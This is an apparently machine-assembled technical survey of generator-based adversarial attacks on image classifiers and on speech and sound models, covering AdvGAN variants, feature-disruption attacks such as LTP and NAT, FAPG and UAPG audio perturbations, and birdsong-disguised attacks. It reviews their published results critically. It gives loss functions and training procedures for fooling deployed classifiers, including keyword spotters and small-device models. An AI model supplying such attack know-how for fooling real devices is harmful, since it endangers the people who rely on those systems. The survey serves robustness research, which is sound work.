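The reported success rates for AdvGAN++ are 98.4% on MNIST, 97.2% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet and 99.9% on a wide ResNet, which are 0.1, 2.5 and 0.6 points above AdvGAN's original figures. The comparison is uneven because the AdvGAN++ loss only pushes an image away from its true label, while AdvGAN's rates are for targeted attacks, which are harder. The paper claims that AdvGAN++ is more efficient to train and run but gives no timings.

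Transfer depended heavily on which model supplied the features. Examples made with the wide ResNet fooled the smaller ResNet 89.4% of the time, while those made with the smaller one fooled the wide one 48.2% of the time. The transfer rate between two MNIST networks was 20.2%.

AI-GAN removes the limit of one target label per generator. In *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2021) give the generator the target label t as a second input and draw a new random t for each training image. One network can then produce perturbations targeting any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

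They also give the discriminator a second output. Besides judging whether an image is clean or altered, it names the image's class. It learns to do so on the generator's images and on adversarial examples from seven-step PGD, with the correct labels. The generator maximises

$$\log f_t(x') + \log D_t(x') - L_S.$$

Here f_t and D_t are the probabilities that the target model and the discriminator assign to t, and L_S measures how well the discriminator separates clean images from altered ones. The generator therefore has to fool two classifiers, one of which was trained on strong gradient attacks. Bai and colleagues also pre-train the part of the generator that encodes the image, so that it extracts useful features from the start of attack training.

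In white-box tests, AI-GAN's average targeted success rate was 95.4% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet and 95.8% on the wide ResNet. The paper reports that AdvGAN did better on the ResNet and worse on the wide ResNet, but it swaps AdvGAN's two CIFAR-10 figures. With the original numbers, AI-GAN scores 0.7 points higher than AdvGAN on the ResNet and 3.5 points lower on the wide ResNet. So its advantage over AdvGAN is that it handles many targets, rather than a consistently higher success rate. AI-GAN also reached 87.8% to 90.5% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 92.9% on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Bai and colleagues don't test the design without the PGD attacker or the pre-training, so it is unclear which change made these larger datasets manageable.

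Bai and colleagues present AI-GAN as a tool for testing Internet-of-Things systems, but their experiments didn't use any IoT devices. They attacked ordinary image classifiers with digital images. They didn't test a quantised model or a camera, or measure how the generator runs on a small processor. AI-GAN and AdvGAN each made 1,000 examples in under 0.01 seconds, while PGD took 0.7 seconds.

### Training AdvGAN for transfer

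GE-AdvGAN suits an attacker who can't query the target model. The method, from Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GE-AdvGAN*, keeps AdvGAN's discriminator and changes the gradient that teaches the generator to fool the surrogate. During training, it works as follows:

1. The generator produces an altered image x′.
2. The program makes ten copies of x′ and adds faint noise to each. It converts every copy into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, randomly rescales those frequencies, and converts the copy back into pixels.
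3. It computes the gradient of the surrogate's classification loss on each copy, averages the ten gradients and keeps only the signs.
4. The generator's weights change so that x′ moves in this averaged direction.

Written for N copies x₁ to x_N and a batch of B images, the new direction and fooling loss are

$$g = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y)\Big), \qquad L_{\text{fool}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum x' \cdot g,$$

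with g held constant during the update. Different models are sensitive to different frequencies. A direction that raises the loss on all ten copies is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of the surrogate.

Zhu and colleagues trained the generator against Inception v3 and allowed changes of up to 16 levels. The altered images fooled Inception v4 in 90.9% of cases and a 152-layer ResNet in 88.1%. NAA, a gradient attack on a network's internal features, fooled them in 83.0% and 74.7%. NAA did better on a third network, Inception-ResNet v2, with 80.6% to the generator's 75.1%.

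The improvement over AdvGAN is much larger, at 90.9% against 36.5% on Inception v4, but some of it may come from a poorly trained AdvGAN. This baseline fooled its own surrogate only 54.7% of the time, although Xiao and colleagues had fooled the same architecture every time with a much smaller budget.

NODE-AdvGAN replaces the generator itself. Xie, Wu and He (2024), in *NODE-AdvGAN*, start from the observation that an iterative gradient attack moves an image along a path, one step at a time. Their generator learns such a path. A six-layer network F receives the current image and the time, and outputs a direction of movement:

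$$\frac{dv}{dt} = F(v, t), \qquad v(0) = x.$$

In the experiments, the program solves this equation in five steps of length 0.01, each computing v + 0.01·F(v, t). F gives the direction of each step, which in PGD comes from a classifier's gradient. The losses are the same as AdvGAN's.

The variant NODE-AdvGAN-T makes a separate change by training the generator with a smaller perturbation budget than the attack will use. Xie and colleagues clip the generator's output to 10 levels during training and 15 during testing. They suggest that the tighter limit makes the generator learn patterns that affect many models.

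Their tests on CIFAR-10 separate the effects of the two changes. With VGG16, an older convolutional network, as the surrogate, AdvGAN fooled ResNet34 on 45.6% of images. Replacing the generator left the rate at 45.6%, and lowering the training budget raised it to 71.2%. MI-FGSM, a gradient attack described below, reached 57.7%. On DenseNet121, the three generators scored 34.7%, 40.6% and 65.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the lower training budget, which any clipped generator can use, and Xie and colleagues found that it also helps the original AdvGAN. They chose the 10-level limit by measuring transfer to three networks that are also among the test targets, which may inflate the result slightly.

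The extra steps make NODE-AdvGAN slower than AdvGAN. Altering 10,000 images took 0.12 seconds with AdvGAN, 1.08 seconds with NODE-AdvGAN and 17.1 seconds with I-FGSM, a ten-step gradient attack. These times exclude training the generators.

### Attacking features instead of labels

Generator-only attacks have made more progress on transfer, mainly by changing what the generator tries to disrupt. The cross-domain attack CDA still uses the classifier's final output, but looks at how far the scores have moved from those for the original image:

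$$L_{\text{CDA}} = -\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x') - f(x),\, y\big).$$

Suppose f gives the true label a raw score of 9 and its only rival a 4. At the start of training, x′ equals x, and plain cross-entropy produces almost no gradient because f already gives the true label a probability of 99.3%. The CDA loss uses the differences between the scores for x′ and x, which are all zero, so each label gets a probability of 50%. Its gradient with respect to the scores is about 75 times as large as cross-entropy's.

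"Domain" here means the kind of picture. CDA can train on paintings or cartoons and then attack a classifier of photographs. It uses a surrogate classifier whose weights stay fixed, which some descriptions call a pre-trained discriminator.

LTP, short for Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations, ignores the labels and attacks a layer in the middle of the surrogate. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, describe its loss and use the attack as a baseline. One training step goes like this:

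1. A clean image x passes through the surrogate up to the chosen layer l, and the program records the activations f_l(x). In their tests this is layer 18 of VGG16, which has 512 channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers that responds to some visual feature, such as vertical stripes.
2. The generator alters the image within the budget, and the altered image x′ passes through the same layers to give f_l(x′).
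3. The program computes the squared distance between the two sets of activations.
4. The gradient of this distance flows back through the frozen layers into the generator, whose weights change to increase it.

The loss that the generator minimises is

$$L_{\text{LTP}} = -\big\|f_l(x) - f_l(x')\big\|_2^2.$$

A classifier's final layer is specific to its training and its list of labels, while the middle layers of different networks tend to detect similar textures and parts. A perturbation that disrupts the detection of these shared features is more likely to fool an unfamiliar model. However, the attacker has to choose which layer to target and needs at least one other model to test which layer transfers best.

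BIA (Beyond ImageNet Attack) also works on a middle layer, but minimises the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations. If a change doubles every activation, say from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the squared distance used by LTP is 25, but the cosine similarity used by BIA stays at its maximum of 1 because the direction is the same.

Nakka and Alahi found that LTP and BIA generators put nearly the same circular texture on every image. When they measured how much LTP moved each of the 512 channels, one moved a great deal, a few moved moderately, and 424 hardly moved. A squared loss may encourage this, since moving one activation by 5 adds 25 to the distance, while moving five activations by 1 each adds only 5. Such a perturbation works well only on models that rely on the same few features.

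Their own method, Neuron Attack for Transferability (NAT), trains a separate generator for each channel j, which they call a neuron:

$$L_j = -\big\|f_l^{\,j}(x) - f_l^{\,j}(x')\big\|_2^2.$$

Fully training all 512 generators would take too much compute, so the training is done in stages. All 512 first train on 3.12% of the ImageNet training images, for 15 minutes each. The 40 that transfer best to a separate model, DenseNet121, then train on the full dataset. In an attack, the attacker uses the top-ranked generator first and tries the next if the target's answer shows that it failed.

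The tests covered 41 ImageNet models, with a perturbation budget of 10 levels. The fooling rate is the share of 5,000 validation images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. On a single try, NAT averaged 84.0% on 16 convolutional networks, compared with 71.5% for LTP. On 18 hybrid or efficient models, NAT averaged 53.6% and LTP 35.4%. Seven vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were much harder to fool from a VGG16 surrogate. NAT averaged 25.0% on them, and BIA, the best earlier method, averaged 18.9%.

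Several of the targets belong to families that developers use on phones and small cameras:

| Target model | LTP, one try (%) | NAT, one try (%) | NAT, up to ten tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 60.2 | 84.3 | 95.1 |
| ShuffleNet | 67.7 | 89.0 | 97.4 |
| SqueezeNet | 86.0 | 89.5 | 97.6 |
| MobileViT | 81.8 | 92.1 | 98.3 |
| EfficientNet | 37.3 | 60.6 | 79.8 |

These are standard downloaded models that have not been converted for a device. The ten-try column counts an attack as successful if any of the ten images works. An attacker who owns the same product could test the images on it first. DenseNet121 is one of the models used to choose the generators and also one of the 41 targets. This overlap probably matters little, because choosing with VGG16 alone changed the average rates by at most about two points when the attacker had 40 tries.

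Disrupting features also works better when the target has a different set of labels. Nakka and Alahi attacked nine classifiers of bird species, car models and aircraft with generators trained on ImageNet. GAP and CDA reduced average accuracy from 90.8% to about 70%, LTP and BIA to about 50%, and a single try of NAT to 40.9%. A product often has its own labels, so this test resembles an attack on a device more closely than a test between two ImageNet models does.

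All of these rates are for untargeted attacks. Forcing a chosen label on a classifier with unfamiliar classes is far harder. CD-MTA, by Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, attempts it by giving the generator an example picture x_t of the target class instead of a label. It has no discriminator, and its main loss pulls the features of the altered image towards those of the example:

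$$L_{\text{feat}} = 1 - \cos\big(f_l(x'),\, f_l(x_t)\big).$$

A second loss trains the generator to produce altered images in which its own encoder detects the target's features. Neither loss uses a class label, so an attacker can choose a target picture of something absent from the training data.

Gonçalves and colleagues trained CD-MTA on 200 ImageNet classes and used the other 800 as targets. With VGG19 as the surrogate and a budget of 16 levels, ResNet-50 gave the altered images the chosen label in 30.0% of cases, compared with 11.1% for an earlier method that also takes a target picture and 1.2% for one that takes a text description of the class. Against the classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, CD-MTA succeeded in 5% to 21% of cases. Its success rates on CIFAR-10 were 9% to 13%, which is close to chance.

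They also argue that earlier cross-domain targeted attacks got their results from data leakage. Those methods, including the targeted form of CDA, trained the generator using a surrogate model trained on the target's dataset. An attacker without the manufacturer's training images couldn't do this.

### Generators in the 2026 transfer benchmark

Most of these papers compare a new attack with a few competitors chosen and tuned by the new attack's inventors. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same settings. It used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and, by default, ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The targets were eight standard models, including MobileNet-v2 and ResNet-50 itself, and five defences. One defence was adversarial training, one averaged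 predictions over noisy copies of the input, and three purified the input.

I-FGSM, the simplest iterative attack in the benchmark, is essentially PGD with ten steps and no random start. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step also follows the average direction of earlier ones. GRA averages gradients at several points around the current image and takes smaller steps on pixels where the step direction keeps reversing. MEF looks for regions where the loss stays high even if the image changes slightly. OPS, the most successful attack in the untargeted tests, computes gradients through many random transformations and perturbations of the image.

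The table gives untargeted success rates in per cent. The average covers all 13 targets.

| Attack | Kind | Average | MobileNet-v2 | ViT (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | gradient | 27.7 | 33.6 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | gradient | 38.3 | 53.4 | 14.5 |
| GRA | gradient | 67.9 | 83.5 | 46.3 |
| MEF | gradient | 77.5 | 94.1 | 68.4 |
| OPS | gradient with transformed inputs | 91.2 | 98.6 | 90.6 |
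| GE-AdvGAN | GAN | 52.2 | 90.3 | 18.1 |
| CDA (listed as CDTP) | generator only | 69.6 | 98.4 | 38.3 |
| LTP | generator only | 75.1 | 98.4 | 53.5 |

The generators LTP and CDA easily beat the two basic gradient attacks and score slightly higher than GRA on average. The gradient attack MEF beats both generators, and OPS leads by a wide margin. So generators can transfer better than the gradient attacks that papers most often use as baselines, but not better than the best ones available in 2026. The difference almost disappears on MobileNet-v2, a small convolutional model that LTP, CDA and OPS all fool about 98% of the time. Generators fall behind mainly on transformers.

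As in the paper that introduced it, GE-AdvGAN beats NAA in the benchmark, by 52.2% to 40.5%, but the benchmark also shows that NAA is a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues found similarly weak comparisons in every category, with several newer attacks doing worse than older ones that their inventors had left out.

Small gaps in the table mean little, partly because the averages include ResNet-50, the model on which the gradient attacks computed their perturbations. Without it, the averages drop to 21.7% for I-FGSM, 65.4% for GRA and 73.0% for LTP. It is also unclear whether every generator was trained against ResNet-50. The benchmark lists it as the surrogate for each table of gradient attacks but not for the table of generators. An attack normally does best on its own surrogate, but GE-AdvGAN scored 68.1% on ResNet-50 and 90.1% on VGG-16, which suggests it was trained against another network.

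The success rate counts every altered image that a model gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong anyway. This probably explains why nearly all attacks score about 40% or a little more on the adversarially trained model, even I-FGSM, which transfers badly everywhere else. Wang and colleagues warn that comparisons between categories can mislead, partly because an attacker can combine methods. GE-AdvGAN, for instance, takes its frequency changes from a gradient attack.

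The budget matters at least as much as the choice of attack. LTP fooled MobileNet 60.2% of the time in Nakka and Alahi's test, which had a budget of 10 levels, and MobileNet-v2 98.4% of the time here, with a budget of 16. The surrogate and the way of counting successes may also differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the six extra levels.

### Unequal data and unequal cost

A gradient attack needs a surrogate model and the image to be altered. A generator also needs a training set, and a large one helps. Nakka and Alahi used the full ImageNet training set, about 1.3 million photographs, to attack models that had mostly been trained on the same photographs. Part of LTP's lead over GRA in the benchmark may therefore come from information that GRA did not use. An attacker targeting a camera whose model was trained on private data would have to collect similar pictures or accept weaker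 transfer.

A generator also has to be trained first, but it can then produce adversarial images much faster than gradient attacks. On one graphics card, Zhu and colleagues measured 2,218 images a second for their trained generator, 7.4 for MI-FGSM and 1.3 for NAA. At those rates, 1,000 images would take the generator about half a second and NAA about 13 minutes.

This leaves out training time, which can be roughly estimated from Nakka and Alahi's figures. If training on 3.12% of ImageNet takes 15 minutes, the full set would take about eight hours at the same rate. A single generator would then take less total time than NAA after about 37,000 images, and less than MI-FGSM after about 213,000, ignoring differences between the two teams' hardware. NAT takes far longer to train, with 128 hours for its first stage and another 320 for the 40 full training runs, or nearly 19 days on one machine.

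Most attackers will never alter 37,000 images one by one. For a few photographs, a strong gradient attack takes less computation and transfers better. A generator makes sense for live video, or when someone else has already trained one and published the weights. Nakka and Alahi used published generators for three of their four main baselines.

The benchmark's targeted tests give a similar ranking. The best generator, M3D, which reduces disagreement between several surrogates while it trains, reached the chosen label in 46.8% of cases on average. L2T, a gradient attack that learns which image transformations to apply, reached it in 56.6% with 300 steps per image. A simpler 300-step attack that maximises the target label's raw score reached it in only 14.8%. On MobileNet-v2, the rates were 79.8% for M3D, 88.6% for L2T and 16.7% for the simpler attack.

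### Latent spaces and diffusion models

Some later attacks search the latent space of a generative model that already makes realistic pictures, instead of training a network to output perturbations. The latent space is the space of internal codes from which the model builds images. Song and colleagues used a GAN that produces pictures of a requested class, and searched for a code whose picture a person would still recognize as that class but the target model would label differently. This attack doesn't start from an original photograph, so a perturbation budget doesn't apply.

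Some later attacks use diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps and can also convert an existing photograph into a latent code. DiffAttack alters that code until the decoded picture fools a surrogate model. It also keeps the diffusion model's self-attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to each other, close to those of the original. The changes tend to look more natural than pixel noise because they follow the shapes and textures in the photograph.

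Natural-looking changes don't necessarily transfer well. In the benchmark, DiffAttack averaged 48.2%, well below LTP and CDA. It fooled MobileNet-v2 on 51.3% of images, slightly fewer than MI-FGSM, but it fooled ViT on 30.7%, twice MI-FGSM's rate. DiffAttack is also slower than a trained generator, which needs only a single pass. For each new picture, the attacker has to run a large model repeatedly to search for a code that works.

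## How do generators attack speech and sound models?

A microphone records sound as a sequence of samples, usually 16,000 a second for speech. An audio perturbation adds a small number to each sample, which produces a faint extra sound. A generator can output these numbers much as it outputs changes to pixels, but recordings vary in length. The meaning also depends on the order of the samples, so the generator has to learn patterns over time.

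Timing is a bigger obstacle, because speech arrives over time, whereas an image classifier receives the whole picture at once. If someone says "stop" to a voice-controlled machine and a nearby attacker wants it to register "go", the perturbation has to overlap the "s", before the attacker has heard the rest of the word. An attack that calculates a perturbation for one particular recording can't start until that recording is complete, however fast the calculation is. This doesn't matter to an attacker who alters stored files, or who controls software between the microphone and the model and can briefly delay the audio.

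Much of this research targets keyword spotters, small models that detect a few fixed words, such as "yes", "stop" or an assistant's wake word, in a continuous stream of sound. They have to run all the time, often on a battery, so they are among the most common audio models on small devices. The usual benchmark is Google's Speech Commands, a collection of one-second recordings of single words.

Researchers state the loudness of a perturbation δ relative to a recording x in decibels, using one of two measures:

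$$D = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max|\delta|}{\max|x|}, \qquad \mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_x}{P_\delta}.$$

D compares the perturbation's peak with the recording's peak, so −30 dB means that the perturbation peaks at about 3% of the recording's level. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares their average power P, and 20 dB means that the recording has 100 times the power of the perturbation. Neither measure can be calculated from the other alone, since a single click can have a high peak and very little average power. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) treats an SNR above 20 dB as acceptable and cites a range of −15 to −45 dB for D as tolerable to the ear. Tolerable noise can still be audible, and people in the paper's listening tests noticed the noise but still recognised the original sound.

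### A search that needs only the model's scores

The standard baseline has no generator and uses no gradients. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, attacked a light keyword spotter with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selection and random change:

1. The program makes many copies of a recording and adds random noise to some of the samples in each.
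2. It sends every copy to the model and reads the probability of the target word.
3. It picks pairs of copies, favouring those with high probabilities, and mixes each pair into a new copy. Occasionally it adds a little more noise.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the model outputs the target word, or gives up after 500 rounds.

Alzantot and colleagues used a black-box attack in which the attacker sees the model's scores. The noise could change only the lowest eight of each sample's 16 bits, or at most 255 steps on a scale that runs to 32,767. They targeted nine wrong words for each of 500 recordings, and 87% of the 4,500 attempts succeeded. The median time to attack a one-second recording was 37 seconds on a desktop graphics card.

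Twenty-three people then labeled 1,500 of the successful clips. They gave the original word for 89%, the attacker's word for 0.6% and something else for 9.4%. The study doesn't report how often people mislabel unaltered clips, so some of the 9.4% may be ordinary mishearing.

Many keyword spotters first convert sound into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact summary of how the energy in each short slice of sound is spread across pitches. Alzantot and colleagues avoided gradients partly because they believed that nobody could efficiently compute one through this conversion. Later attacks did so, so the MFCC step doesn't protect a keyword spotter from an attacker who has its weights.

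Larger speech models were no safer from white-box attacks. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used iterative gradient optimisation to make DeepSpeech, Mozilla's speech-to-text system, transcribe recordings as any chosen phrase. The attack succeeded every time, and the altered waveforms were more than 99.9% similar to the originals.

### FAPG, a generator for any target label

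*Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces the fast audio adversarial perturbation generator (FAPG), which replaces the search for a perturbation with a single pass through a network. The team is different from the one behind NODE-AdvGAN. FAPG has no discriminator. Its generator G is Wave-U-Net, a network designed to separate the sources in a mixed recording. Five blocks of layers shorten the sequence step by step, and five more restore its original length.

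One round of training goes as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of 100 recordings and draws one target label t at random.
2. The recordings pass through the first half of G. At the narrowest point, the program attaches an embedding E_t, a block of trainable numbers that belongs to label t.
3. The second half of G outputs a perturbation for each recording. The program clips every value to the range from −τ to τ and adds the perturbation to the recording.
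4. The target model f classifies the result, and the gradient of the loss changes both G and E_t.

With δ_t for the clipped perturbation, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+\delta_t),\, t\big) + \beta\,\|\delta_t\|_2,$$

with β set to 0.1. Like the earliest image generators, FAPG combines a fooling term, here the cross-entropy, with a plain penalty on size. Nothing in this loss favours a perturbation that sounds natural.

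The bound τ shrinks during training. For speech, it starts at 0.1 and drops to 0.05 after 3,000 of the 10,000 steps and to 0.03 after 7,000. Xie and colleagues found that training converges better this way, possibly because G can first find any perturbation that works and then learn to make it quieter. If the bound were tight from the start, G might learn to change almost nothing, as AdvGAN did in three of the tests by Lu and colleagues.

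The embeddings save a lot of memory. Separate generators for the 109 speakers in one test would take up 259 megabytes, whereas one generator with 109 embeddings takes up 3.5, so each extra target adds roughly ten kilobytes. But the embeddings also limit the design, because each has a fixed shape that must match the data it joins, whereas Wave-U-Net itself can process recordings of different lengths. In the experiments, all recordings for a given task had the same length, so the results don't show how well FAPG works on varying lengths.

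Xie and colleagues tested FAPG on three tasks, with white-box access during training. The speech commands model distinguishes ten words, the speaker recognition model distinguishes 109 voices, and the environmental sound model distinguishes ten kinds of noise, such as sirens and drilling. The table gives targeted success rates and the time needed to alter one recording.

| Task | Accuracy on unaltered sound (%) | FAPG, 0.05 s | PGD | Carlini–Wagner attack |
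|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech commands | 89.2 | 97.77% | 96.03%, 1.36 s | 97.92%, 9.16 s |
| Speaker recognition | 92.8 | 98.35% | 97.47%, 4.33 s | 98.08%, 10.74 s |
| Environmental sound | 83.4 | 92.93% | 91.74%, 1.85 s | 92.55%, 4.69 s |

The generator matches the iterative attacks here, which image generators often fail to do. Every attack could change each sample by at most 0.03 for speech and 0.05 for environmental sound. Xie and colleagues report that the resulting loudness D is about −30 dB for speech and −18 dB for environmental sound. At −18 dB, the perturbation's peak is about an eighth of the recording's peak, which is near the loud end of the tolerable range. Even the speech limit is almost four times the largest change that Alzantot and colleagues allowed, so louder noise and access to the weights both contribute to FAPG's higher success rate on speech commands.

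The advertised speed-up of "up to 214×" comes from FAPG's most favourable comparison, with the Carlini–Wagner attack on speaker recognition (0.05 seconds against 10.74). FAPG is 27 to 87 times faster than PGD. FGSM is as fast as FAPG but reached the target in only 1.7% to 14.5% of cases. These times exclude training the generator. The researchers imagine an attacker who records a victim and generates the perturbation on a mobile device, but they don't report any timings on one.

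Another test limited every attack to 0.065 seconds, enough for about one step of PGD. PGD's success rate fell to 12.0% on speech commands, 1.0% on speaker recognition and 10.1% on environmental sound, close to the scores of about 10%, 0.9% and 10% that an attack with no effect might get. This confirms that one step of PGD is useless, but it doesn't show what an attacker could achieve with five steps in a third of a second.

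Perturbations can be much quieter when the attacker accepts any wrong answer. *Learning to fool the speaker recognition* (2020) trains a small convolutional network, also without a discriminator, to add a perturbation directly to the waveform. The network ran faster than real time. The target model named the wrong speaker for 99.2% of sentences at an average SNR of 57.2 dB, which means the recording had about 500,000 times the power of the perturbation. In a 16-bit file, such a perturbation may amount to only a few quantization steps per sample, so rounding or compression could plausibly destroy it.

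### UAPG, a perturbation prepared in advance

FAPG needs the finished recording, so it can't solve the timing problem, even at 0.05 seconds. The universal audio adversarial perturbation generator (UAPG), from the same paper, removes the recording from the generator's input. It starts from a trained FAPG and replaces the recording with a vector U of the same length, initially random. The perturbation for label t is

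$$v_t = \mathrm{clip}\big(G_t(U),\, -\tau,\, \tau\big),$$

where G_t is the generator with the embedding for t attached. In each of 8,000 training steps, the program draws a random label, computes v_t and adds it to 100 different recordings. The loss is the same as before, but its gradient now changes only U. Recordings pull U in different directions, and what remains is a vector whose perturbations work on most of them. The attacker then runs G once per label and stores the results. During an attack, there is nothing left to compute.

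With white-box access during training, the stored perturbations produced the chosen label for 89.9% of speech commands, 89.6% of speaker recordings and 86.1% of environmental sounds. These rates are seven to nine percentage points below FAPG's, a modest drop given that the attacker doesn't need to know what the victim will say.

In their paper's summary, Xie and colleagues report that UAPG raised the fooling rate, the share of altered recordings that get any wrong label, by 37.22% in the white-box setting and 29.98% in the black-box setting. Both increases are differences in percentage points, and both apply only to speech commands. In the white-box test, UAPG scored 90.03% and an earlier untargeted attack scored 52.78%. That is a gap of 37.25 points, slightly more than the summary reports, and a relative increase of 71%. The black-box figures are 73.48% and 43.5%. Xie and colleagues don't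 say how loud the competing perturbations were, so some of the gap could come from volume.

UAPG has a much smaller lead over targeted universal attacks that optimise the perturbation directly, without a generator. On speaker recognition, it scored 89.6%, against 86.2% for an earlier attack by several of the same researchers. On environmental sound, it scored 86.05%, against 85.40% for the method of Abdoli and colleagues, a difference of about six recordings in a test set of 874. A generator's speed is no advantage here, because a universal perturbation has to be computed only once. UAPG's main advantage is convenience, since one trained vector yields a perturbation for every label.

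Abdoli and colleagues tried two direct methods. The greedy method goes through the recordings one by one and, whenever the current perturbation fails, adds the smallest extra change that makes it work. The penalty method uses batches and minimises the perturbation's loudness plus a score-gap term like the one Carlini and Wagner introduced for images. For speech, they attacked the model that won a 2017 contest in recognising Speech Commands. Using 3,000 recordings, the penalty method found perturbations that made the model give the chosen label for 85.0% of more than 158,000 test recordings. Untargeted perturbations succeeded on 87.5%. Under attack, the model's accuracy was 19% on the contest's own scoring system.

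Direct optimisation can also work with very little data. In a test on an environmental sound model, Abdoli and colleagues built each perturbation from a single recording. On average, untargeted perturbations caused a wrong label for 69.8% of the test set, and targeted ones produced the chosen label for 60.2%. FAPG and UAPG both used a full training set, which an attacker may not have.

Targeted universal attacks are weakest at transferring to other models. For the black-box test on speech commands, Xie and colleagues trained UAPG on a surrogate from earlier research on keyword spotting for microcontrollers, then attacked a different network without querying it. Fooling rates were 73.5% on speech commands, 80.5% on speaker recognition and 69.3% on environmental sound. These rates include any recordings that the model mislabels even without an attack, about one in six for environmental sound.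 They also don't measure how often the target model gave the label the attacker wanted.

Tests by Abdoli and colleagues suggest that targeted perturbations may not often produce the chosen label when transferred to another model. When they moved these perturbations between five environmental sound models, the penalty method produced the chosen label in 10% to 25% of cases, compared with about 10% by chance among ten classes. The greedy method produced it in 11% to 53%. An attacker without the model's weights can probably stop a device from recognising a command, but has much less control over which command it registers instead.

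UAPG also leaves part of the timing problem unsolved, because its training adds the perturbation at the same position in every one-second clip. An attacker near a device doesn't know exactly when the victim will start to speak, and a keyword spotter processes overlapping windows of sound that may cut the perturbation at any point. Training with random shifts might help. Playing the perturbation through a loudspeaker weakens it further, and Abdoli and colleagues report that their own universal perturbations don't perform well over the air.

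### Speech attacks with a discriminator

AdvGAN's three-network design applies directly to sound. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020) call it a three-party game in *Targeted Speech Adversarial Example Generation With Generative Adversarial Network*. Their generator takes a speech clip and a target label and outputs a perturbation. They report that the attack runs much faster than optimisation-based attacks and that the clips keep acceptable sound quality.

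Yu, Hu and Ye (2024), in *Speech Adversarial Sample Generation Method Based on Class-Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, changed how the generator receives the label and how it processes sound. A trainable layer turns the label into a vector as long as the recording, and the generator receives the two side by side. Small encoder-decoder networks inside the generator's layers pick up patterns at several time scales, from brief consonants to whole syllables. The generator's loss is

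$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathbb{E}\log\big(1-D(x',t)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),t\big) + \eta\,\|x'-x\|_2,$$

where D is now the discriminator, which also receives the label. Training starts with the generator and discriminator alone, and the target network joins in a second stage.

In white-box tests on Speech Commands, this attack succeeded 95.7% of the time at an SNR of 23.5 dB. Yu and colleagues ran the earlier design by Wang and colleagues against the same network and got 92.2% at 20.3 dB. Against a music genre classifier, the newer attack succeeded 95.7% of the time and the earlier one 90.6%. The newer generator therefore succeeded more often on both tasks, and it added about half as much noise power to the speech clips. One of the two other baselines was originally built for synthesising Mandarin singing, so beating it is weak evidence of an advance on the state of the art.

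Yu and colleagues do not make clear how they count successes. They describe the success rate as the share of clips that get the target label, but their formula counts every misclassified clip. They also conclude that the network's accuracy fell to 4.3%, which is 100% minus the success rate. If the rate counts only clips that got the target label, this is right only if every other clip kept its correct label. They ran no listening test, and base their claim that people can hardly hear the perturbation on computed quality scores. For two of the ten words, "on" and "stop", the average SNR was below 20 dB.

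These results don't show that a discriminator helps. Yu and colleagues attribute their gains to the new generator layers and don't test the attack without the discriminator. FAPG reached 97.8% on Speech Commands without a discriminator, though against a different network and with a different limit on loudness.

A discriminator can make training harder, as it can with images. In *Adversarial Examples for Keyword Spotting Systems using GANs*, an undated student project, Khyalia, Khandelwal and Kumar applied AdvGAN to a keyword spotter and found the training unstable. Even after extensive tuning, the attack only cut the model's accuracy from 94.1% to 71.6%. This may be partly because they set the hinge loss's threshold c to zero, which turns the loss into a plain penalty on the size of the perturbation. In AdvGAN's own tests on images, a plain penalty did worse than the hinge. The students'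 generator alters a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's pitches over time, instead of the waveform. They turned examples back into sound and found them very similar to the originals, but they don't report whether the model still mislabels the resulting audio.

### Perturbations that imitate birdsong

The discriminators above compare altered speech with genuine speech. Yakura, Akimoto and Sakuma (2019), in *Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers*, instead trained one on recordings of birds. Their generator turns random noise z into a short sound, and the discriminator compares that sound, without the speech, with real birdsong v. The objective is

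$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_v\big[\log D(v)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[L_f(x+G(z),\,t)\big].$$

The first two terms are those of an ordinary GAN and make G(z) sound like a bird. The last term is low when the target model assigns the label t to the speech clip with the birdsong added. Unlike FAPG's loss, this objective does not limit loudness. The idea is that people will ignore a familiar background sound even when they hear it clearly, so the attacker can use a much larger perturbation.

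Yakura and colleagues attacked the same kind of keyword spotter as Alzantot and colleagues did, with white-box access. They added generated birdsong to clips of "yes" and "no" so that the model labelled them "stop". When 25 people listened to one clip of each, all of them wrote down the original words. Six mentioned birds in the background, and none found the clips suspicious. The listening test is better evidence of concealment than a decibel figure, but it covers only two clips, and the paper gives no success rate for the audio attack. The generator receives no speech as input and learns birdsong for a single clip. Each new clip therefore needs its own training run, so the attack loses the speed that usually justifies using a generator.

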